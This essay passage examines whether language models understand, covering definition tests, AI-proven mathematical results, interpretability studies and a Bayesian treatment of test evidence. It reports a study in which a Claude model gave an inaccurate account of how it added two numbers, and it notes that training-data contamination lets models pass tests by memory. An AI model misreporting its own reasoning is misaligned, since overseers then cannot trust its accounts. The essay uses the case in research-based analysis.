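A test of whether a model understands definitions should include both correct and faulty ones, and the model has to tell them apart. A program that always answered "incorrect" would detect every faulty definition without understanding any of them. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each, for example by dropping "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". Most models they tested recognised the faulty versions well but also rejected many correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, often accepting definitions after noticing problems with them.

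### Proofs that nobody had written

Somebody already knew the answers to all of these tests. But AI systems have also worked on open mathematical problems, and in 2026 they proved some of them. Earlier systems had already improved on known results. Lin gives the example of AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to guide its search. On 67 problems from several areas of mathematics, it rediscovered the best solutions known for most of them and found better solutions for several others.

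These systems can't have retrieved the new results, because nobody had written them down. Blind search isn't plausible either, because a long proof has many possible next steps at every point, so the number of possible proofs grows as quickly as the number of conversations in Block's table. Something must have guided the systems towards promising steps. People are guided by a sense of why the theorem might be true, which was Santoro and colleagues' example of meaningful behaviour.

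Human mathematicians build on earlier work, and a large part of what they do is choosing which of thousands of methods to combine. A sceptic could object that the systems recombined methods from their training text, but this objection describes something that human mathematicians also do.

Some of the credit may also belong to the checker. Lin describes earlier systems, such as FunSearch, in which a language model proposed mathematical constructions and another program scored them. Lin thinks the new results came from the guided search, not from the model alone. Checking helps most with counterexamples, because one correct guess is enough to disprove a conjecture. Lucky guessing is less likely to produce a long proof, because every step has to be right.

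A checked proof also does not weaken Searle's argument. The program that checks a proof tests only whether each step follows the rules, and the man in the room could write out a proof by following rules. The proofs do show a very high level of functional understanding, at least of the kind that mathematical reasoning requires.

Inventing a concept would be a further achievement. Santoro and colleagues regarded making useful new conventions as stronger evidence of symbol use than following old ones. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois used what he called groups to explain why some equations can't be solved by a general formula, and mathematicians now use groups throughout their subject. But someone can also solve an open problem by using existing concepts in a new way, so counting solved problems or confirming that a proof is correct can't show that a system has introduced such a concept.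 To find out, we would have to look for new definitions in the proofs, check whether they shorten or explain the argument, and see whether mathematicians start to use them for other problems, which could take years.

### Looking inside

Block's argument gives us a reason to examine how a model produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that recent research on the inner workings of models makes it hard to maintain that they merely imitate patterns, provided that we also have a theory of what understanding is. On their account, to understand is to connect things that would otherwise be separate. They describe three levels:

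- Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they strengthened the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge in answers about other things.
- Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts through facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT's internal record of the board is a simple case.
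- Principled understanding connects many facts through one method that produces them all.

A 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows the difference the last level makes. They trained a small transformer on about 30% of the possible sums on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The model soon got all of these right but almost none of the others, because it had only memorised answers. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

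Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The model had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining their angles, using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *w* sets how far each step goes round the circle. When the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used the important angles, the model did much worse.

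Early in training, this model was a small version of Block's machine. It would have got full marks on a test containing only sums it had seen, both before and after it learned the method. Researchers found the difference by testing the model on new sums, and explained it by examining the network.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that models often use several different mechanisms at once, and that this makes them unlike people. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion, so this isn't a reason to deny that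 the model can add. But it does show that a good explanation is weak evidence about what is happening inside the model.

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still doubt that it shows understanding. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", though the completed phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. In Shanahan's view, no mechanism that a bare language model develops can in itself respond to whether a sentence is true, because the model can't check the sentence against anything outside text.

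The nursery rhyme shows that a model can predict a word without knowing a fact, but not that it always does so. If the model also works out that someone who drives south from Rwanda will need Burundian money, and if changing an internal state about Burundi's location changes that answer too, it has more than a habit of writing one word after others. Nothing similar follows from "Twinkle, twinkle". Shanahan's point about checking is harder to answer for a bare model, but he was writing about simple systems from 2022 and didn't claim that no system built on a language model could have beliefs. Many systems can now search the web or run a program and change their answers if the result contradicts them.

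Evidence from inside a model is therefore a good answer to Block, who asked for the right kind of process, but it can't satisfy Searle, who thought no program was the right kind. It also doesn't show whether any experience accompanies the process, because Beckmann and Queloz's levels describe only how information is organised and used.

### How much a passed test should count

A test tells us something only if systems that understand are more likely to pass it than systems that don't. We can work out how much it tells us. Suppose we think at first that a system is equally likely to understand a word or to be a mimic, and it passes a test. Then

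P(understands | passes) = 0.5*u* / (0.5*u* + 0.5*m*)

where *u* is the share of systems with understanding that pass, and *m* is the share of mimics that pass. The table compares two tests, with invented numbers.

| | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that understand and pass (*u*) | 95% | 90% |
| Mimics that pass (*m*) | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of understanding after a pass | 51% | 82% |
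| Probability of understanding after a fail | 33% | 11% |

Passing the easy test should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a system understands, although nearly every system that understands would pass it. Passing the harder test is much better evidence, even though more of the systems that understand would fail it. Two people who agree on how good a test is can still disagree about the system that passed it, because they may have started with different estimates. Someone who gave understanding only a 5% chance before the harder test, for example, should raise that to about 19% after a pass.

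A language model can easily write a sentence with "drell" in it. A mimic would find it harder to say whether the landlord received the drelled letters, or to give the circumference of a circle after someone has redefined π.

The value of *m* depends on the kind of mimic. One that can substitute a whole phrase for "drell" would pass the landlord question almost as often as a system that understood the word. If we define a mimic as something that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious grasp of what it says, *u* and *m* are equal for every test of behaviour, and the probability stays at 50% however many tests the system passes.

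Asking more questions of the same type may add little, because a shortcut that works for one will often work for the rest. If two tests like the harder one were independent, passing both would raise the probability that a system understands from 50% to about 95%. If every system that passed the first test also passed the second, whether or not it understood, the probability would stay at 82%, where the first test had left it.

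Tests also get worse with age. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published stories about false beliefs that researchers later used to test it. Once a test and its answer are in the training text, a mimic can pass by remembering the answer, which raises *m*. Invented words help here because anyone can make up a new one in a few seconds.

The questions about the word also have to be new, and good ones can come from cases the definition doesn't cover. Suppose Sita writes a letter, leaves it in a drawer for a year and then posts it. Did she drell it? The definition doesn't say how long a letter has to stay unsent. A system that understood the word should notice this, suggest a sensible way to settle it, and stick to that decision when asked about a letter that waited only a week.
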